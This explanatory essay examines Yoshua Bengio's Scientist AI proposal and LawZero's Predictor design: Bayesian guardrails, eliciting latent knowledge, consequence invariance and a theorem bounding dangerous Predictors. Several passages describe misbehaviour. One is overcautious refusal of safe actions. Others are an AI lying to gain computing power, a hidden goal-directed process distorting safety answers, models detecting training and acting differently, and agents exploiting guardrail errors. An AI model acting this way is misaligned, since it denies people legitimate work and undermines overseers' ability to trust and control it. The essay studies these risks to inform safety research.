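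Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, studied slightly different losses and also found that the number of training samples needed depends on coverage. In another of Yu's results, this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible partial and finished objects times the number of steps needed to build one, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved. For causal graphs with 20 variables, it would be hopelessly large. A network that learns a real pattern may need far fewer samples, but then the guarantee depends on the pattern holding for theories outside its training samples.

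GFlowNets also miss modes in practice. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, trained a GFlowNet on a target with two separate rings of high scores, adding some random moves for exploration. The network put most of its probability on one ring and little on the more distant one. Random moves rarely reach a distant mode if every path to it passes through low-scoring regions.

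Their remedy is to train a second GFlowNet that looks for high-scoring objects to which the first gives too little probability. The first then trains on samples from both. In one test, the system searched a space of about 10^13 short proteins for ones that might kill microbes, and found roughly ten times as many distinct promising candidates as earlier methods. This is encouraging, but the number found doesn't show how many modes the system missed. The space is also tiny compared with the space of theories about the world.

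More computing power can therefore make the sampler more accurate, especially if developers use it for exploration. In his February 2024 post, Bengio also suggested that if a situation looked risky, the AI could keep sampling theories and refining its estimates before deciding, much as the Go program AlphaGo searches possible moves before it plays. But the extra computation could also refine theories the network already represents without finding the one it is missing.

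### No worse than any human

Bengio sorted the network's possible errors into three kinds:

| Error | Likely effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing theory | The AI may be confident that a harmful action is safe | Explore more widely and include human theories |
| Spurious theory | The AI may refuse a safe action | Sample the theory and check it against the data |
| Slightly wrong probability | The estimate of harm is somewhat inaccurate | Train further and allow a margin of error |

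He considered missing theories by far the most dangerous. Spurious theories seem harmless if the guardrail searches for a cautious theory, since an extra theory can at worst add a false alarm. They are more worrying if the guardrail averages the theories' predictions, because a spurious theory that predicts no harm would take weight from the others and could bring the estimate below the threshold.

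Because no search can cover every possible theory, Bengio proposed a weaker guarantee in the talk. Training would cover at least the theories that people have written down. If any of them fit the data and predicted disaster, the AI would take that prediction into account. The guarantee about an action would then be that "no human would find that particular action outrageously dangerous". The action might still be very dangerous, but people wouldn't have seen the danger either.

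Bengio wanted the AI to express its theories in something close to ordinary language, so that developers could translate published theories into the same form and use them in training, without waiting for the network to discover them. The AI would give little weight to conspiracy theories and other ideas that contradict the data.

This seems much more achievable than covering every theory, and it would improve on a system that ignores known dangers. But people often recognize danger without having written down a theory of it, and some dangers become clear only when someone combines several theories. The guarantee is also weakest for an AI that invents technologies nobody has studied, because published theories may not predict the harm they cause.

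### Would it work outside the laboratory?

A listener who worked on Bayesian inference at MIT told Bengio that some researchers there didn't expect amortized inference to work, because a network that had learned to infer the layout of a scene from images might suddenly have to infer it from sounds. Bengio answered that this was ordinary generalization. The network would need sounds in its training data, but large AI models already handle several kinds of input. He expected a network that had learned causes to cope better with unfamiliar situations, and to output "I don't know" when it couldn't.

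The success of large models supports the first part of this answer. The second part is less convincing, because a network's uncertainty estimates are correct only if its approximate posterior is still accurate in the new situation. If the posterior is missing a mode, the network would be confident when it should be uncertain. Further training on the new problem could help, but it would reduce the speed that makes amortized inference attractive.

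Another listener asked whether Bengio meant to train one enormous GFlowNet to produce theories of the whole world. He replied that a complete theory would be too big, and that training would be too slow if the network had to finish one before learning anything from it. The GFlowNet would instead produce theories in pieces, much as scientists write papers that each explain a small part of the world and can be tested separately. This makes the task more manageable, but Bengio did not explain how to combine the pieces' probabilities into a reliable estimate of harm. He said the systems he had built so far were small compared with a full model of the world.

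Critics on an online forum asked whether this approach would improve on an ensemble, a handful of ordinary networks trained from different random starting points. They argued that each trained network is roughly a random draw from the posterior, so if all of them classify an action as safe, the posterior probability of harm is probably low.

An ensemble takes little compute, but it can miss unlikely theories. If a theory has a posterior of 2%, the chance that ten independent draws all miss it is 0.98^10, or about 82%. With a method that represents the posterior itself, designers could detect the theory and decide how much attention to give it. The critics replied that an AI that heeded such unlikely theories would refuse almost everything. They also asked why Bayesian methods weren't already more popular if they worked better. A defender answered that the calculations had been too difficult,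 which is the problem Bengio wants to solve.

The experiments with causal graphs offer some evidence on this dispute because two of the rival methods resemble ensembles. Both repeatedly resample the data and fit one graph to each version. In the five-variable tests of JSP-GFN, their correlations with the exact posterior were 0.635 and 0.570, compared with 0.998 for the GFlowNet. On the protein data in the table, however, one of them did about as well as DAG-GFlowNet. A GFlowNet can thus represent uncertainty much better than an ensemble on problems small enough to check, but it would have to keep that advantage on far larger problems to justify the extra resources.

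## How the proposal became the Scientist AI

In 2023, Bengio called his "AI pure scientist" incomplete because it couldn't act, but fourteen months later he made a similar system the foundation of his program. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed a *Scientist AI*, which explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It has separate parts for generating theories and answering questions, like the design in Bengio's revised *AI Scientists* post. Its intended uses were to help human scientists, to check the actions of AI agents, and eventually to help researchers build more capable AI safely.

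Much of the 2023 scheme remained in the later papers. The training target was still the Bayesian posterior, a guardrail still blocked risky actions, and more computing power was still supposed to bring more safety. But the talk relied for safety on a limit on the estimated harm of each action, while the later papers rely mainly on honesty. An honest system, in this sense, can still be wrong, but it bases its answers on its data and prior, never on the effects those answers might have.

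In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts LawZero's initial funding at $40 million, all from philanthropists. In 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that the figure was about US$35 million and that he expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions.

Bengio and colleagues set out the current design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero announced in July 2026. The main component is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true in a given context. Another network, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that might be relevant to the question, and the system can average the Predictor's answers over them. This is again amortized inference, but with sentences instead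 of causal graphs. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, selects which answers to release and applies the guardrail.

### Knowing whether a theory predicts harm

The new design is partly an answer to the strongest objection to the 2023 scheme. The guardrail needs the probability of harm under each theory. This was easy to calculate in the bandit experiment, where harm meant that a reward exceeded a limit. But a theory of the real world could be a program too complicated for people to read, with no part that is labeled as harm to people. The critics on the online forum argued that nearly all the difficulty lies in this step, and that even a perfect posterior over theories would achieve little without it.

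They recognized it as a general form of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned rather than what a human would believe or say. Paul Christiano and two colleagues described the problem in 2021 with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI guards the diamond while people watch through a camera, and a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI's model of the vault may include the theft. But to train the AI to answer questions, developers can only use examples that people can label. In those examples, "Is the diamond there?" and "Would a person watching think it is there?" have the same answer, so training can't determine which question the AI learns to answer.

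A defender of Bengio's scheme suggested keeping many candidate definitions of harm and blocking an action if any of them counted the outcome as harmful. The critics replied that using every possible definition would block every action, and that finding a shorter list that includes the right definition is about as hard as the original problem. They thought human-readable theories would help, and they wanted to see some on a task where developers would normally use an unreadable neural network.

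### Separating claims from facts

Bengio (2025) gave a reply in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a keynote at a later Alignment Workshop. It begins with the training data, where software rewrites every text as a statement that is certainly true. A post about the flat Earth becomes "someone wrote that the Earth is flat", with the author, source and date if known. Only proofs, program outputs and direct measurements get the plain form, "X is true". Engineers can choose the form for a whole data source at once, so nobody has to check each sentence. The 2026 paper specifies what this software must do but doesn't supply a finished algorithm.

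The model then learns to explain the data. Its explanation of why someone wrote X must include "X is true" as a possible cause, along with others such as the writer's motives. It therefore has to give X a probability, even on subjects like politics and psychology, where the data contain few verified facts. If many people write that the Earth is flat, a shared false belief explains their posts better than a flat Earth does, because the false belief fits the rest of the data.

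After training, users can ask the model whether a person would write X or whether X is true. The first question gets roughly the answer an ordinary language model would give, and the second should get the model's own estimate. In the vault example, the guardrail would use the second question to check whether the diamond is there.

This works only if the plain form keeps its meaning on subjects where the model has seen few verified facts. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, because one fact can explain many reports in different sources and languages, so the intended meaning explains the data most compactly. They treat this as an assumption and suggest testing whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. When a listener at the keynote asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that these meanings drift.

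He was probably right to worry. "A well-informed person would believe X" also explains many reports, and it gives the same answer as "X is true" for nearly all proofs and measurements. A model that learned this meaning could answer consistently in every language, but it would fail in cases like the vault, where well-informed people are mistaken and most need the guardrail.

### Asking about uncertain events

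In the keynote, Bengio first considered a model that sorts statements into true, false and unknown. He argued that with enough data and computing power, its confident answers will be right, but it may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. He described this as withholding knowledge rather than lying. A guardrail can tolerate this by blocking an action whenever the answer is "unknown", although this also blocks some safe actions.

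Future harm is usually uncertain, so Bengio asks about its posterior probability, which the data and the prior determine. A statement such as "the posterior probability of harm is between 1% and 2%" is then either true or false, even if nobody can yet tell whether harm will occur. In practice, the guardrail would use the network's estimate of this probability with a safety margin. If the limit is 5% and the network's error is at most one percentage point, the guardrail can allow actions with estimates below 4%. But developers would need a reliable figure for the error, and the 2026 paper leaves measuring it to future work.

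Bengio concedes that this doesn't fully solve ELK. It doesn't reveal beliefs that the network can't put into words. A goal-directed process could therefore be hidden in the network's weights, giving coherent explanations while distorting the answers about safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the explanations or have to produce many coordinated errors, and they expect training to make such errors very unlikely.

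### Training without regard to consequences

This expectation depends on what the training rewards. Bengio thinks earlier proposals for question-answering AIs went wrong by rewarding accurate predictions about the future. An AI trained that way could earn more reward by lying if the lie led people to give it more computing power or made the world easier to predict, and a world without people would be even easier to predict.

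Under LawZero's rule of *consequence invariance*, developers can't reward a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, or use those results to choose between saved versions of the network. They train it on a fixed set of past data and can add new observations only for a later training run.

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. If people trusted it enough, publishing a 70% chance of an election victory would make the chance 70%, and publishing 40% would make it 40%, so either forecast would be accurate. The 2025 paper suggested making predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the scaffold published a given forecast. The scaffold then chooses among the forecasts that would be accurate, using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring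 the one with the least predicted harm.

### The probability of a dangerous Predictor

The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns what training produces. A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never giving an answer. At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

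The Predictors that random initialization could produce can be sorted into bands of nearly equal training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that fraction in any band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training never increases a band's fraction more than a thousandfold, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

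Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because they consider only harms that require very large errors or many coordinated ones. Their example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severely harming 100 users might require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

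Real mistakes would probably share causes. A single false belief, such as that depending on a chatbot does users no harm, could lead to all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of the Predictors in some band held that belief, R_shell would be at least 1%. Training would penalize the belief if it conflicted with the posterior, but a network with a moderately low loss might still hold it. The paper acknowledges that its estimate of rarity can fail if dangerous errors lie along common directions within a band.

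Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialized network couldn't do without incredible luck. That description makes the assumption sound safer than it is, because almost no random network predicts well, and a low-loss band contains only the rare ones that do. A typical random network's incompetence is weak evidence about how many of those rare networks are dangerous.

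The paper argues that C_bad should be small because of consequence invariance. Training has no signal that favors harmful outcomes, so it could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is a good reason to avoid rewarding consequences, but it doesn't put a number on C_bad, and nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Testers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

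The talk's rule and the theorems about cautious theories concerned the risk of single actions. The new theorem differs from the later of those theorems in what it takes for granted:

| | Cautious theories (2024) | Dangerous Predictors (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | The true risk of each action | The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor |
| Takes for granted | The computer calculates posteriors exactly | The exact posterior recognizes the relevant dangers |
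| Main unknown | The prior of the true theory | C_bad and R_shell |

The 2026 theorem thus allows for an imperfect network, unlike the earlier one. But it measures danger by the posterior rather than the truth, so a Predictor could count as safe and still cause a disaster if the data contain no evidence of the hazard. The paper also assumes that a guardrail with the exact posterior would keep the total risk over a series of answers within the limit.

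The theorem doesn't cover adversarial questions, deliberately skewed data, interacting Predictors, agents built on top of a Predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover misuse, although Bengio now thinks people are more likely to use AI to seize power than to lose control of AI by accident.

### Experiments so far

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. As of 25 November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no experiment testing this or any other claim about the Predictor.

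The one experiment on the page tested whether language models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, can detect interference with their activations, the numbers they compute internally. While a model processed one sentence of a text, the researchers either switched off some of its activations or added random noise to them, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds of interference apart. Developers sometimes switch off activations during training, so a model might use such signals to detect that it is in training and behave differently. This is a reason to worry about current models, but not evidence that the Scientist AI would be safer.

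Bengio plans two direct tests. In the first, LawZero would train a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare its honesty and ability with those of an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether deception declines as fine-tuning continues. Measuring ability has already proved difficult. LawZero found that the benchmark scores of most open models fall after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks.

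### Building an agent from the Predictor

Companies want AI that acts, and Bengio now argues that the Predictor can be used to build it safely. The scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then choose an action based on those estimates. It could plan experiments by estimating which one would best distinguish competing theories, while the guardrail ruled out any that might hurt people. The Predictor would learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without reinforcement learning.

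But an agent that searches for the action with the best estimate may find one whose risk the guardrail underestimates, just as a strong optimizer finds the point where an estimated reward is too high. Bengio agrees that an agent trained separately could defeat any imperfect guardrail this way. He would use one network as both agent and guardrail, and train it so that the agent doesn't optimize heavily where the guardrail is uncertain. The guardrail would also reject actions whose risk estimates are very uncertain.

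This should help where the network's uncertainty estimates are accurate, but a confident mistake could still be exploited. Bengio says similar mathematics can give the agent a guarantee, but he hasn't published the proof. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

### Cost and timing

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, doubted that the approach would be ready in time, because AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars and might build superintelligent agents first. A guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing cost. Patching current systems might achieve most of the same benefit. If patches reduced the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, eliminating the remaining 10% would be worth only a quarter as much as the patches.

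Bengio replied that the Scientist AI can use the same raw data, network architectures and training techniques as current models, so he doesn't expect it to cost much more to train. A guardrail that specializes in assessing harm may need less computing power than the agent. Companies that use a second large model as a monitor already pay for two models, and he doesn't trust such monitors to be honest. He also expects the Scientist AI to reason better than current models, which would make it commercially attractive.

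Bengio plans to release useful parts early, starting with the data-rewriting software and a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model. He hopes these will reduce the risk enough to allow time to build the agent, which could take years. He also supports work on patches, but he considers even a 1% chance of human extinction unacceptable and sees few other approaches that could offer strong guarantees.

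Bengio's reply is more convincing about cost than about timing. A fine-tuned guardrail could arrive fairly soon, but the theorem wouldn't apply to it, because the guarantee requires training from scratch. Training a full-size model that way would cost billions of dollars, which LawZero doesn't have. He hopes that successful small experiments will persuade companies to pay, though he says competition leaves them little attention for a different method. If they don't pay, he thinks a coalition of governments could.
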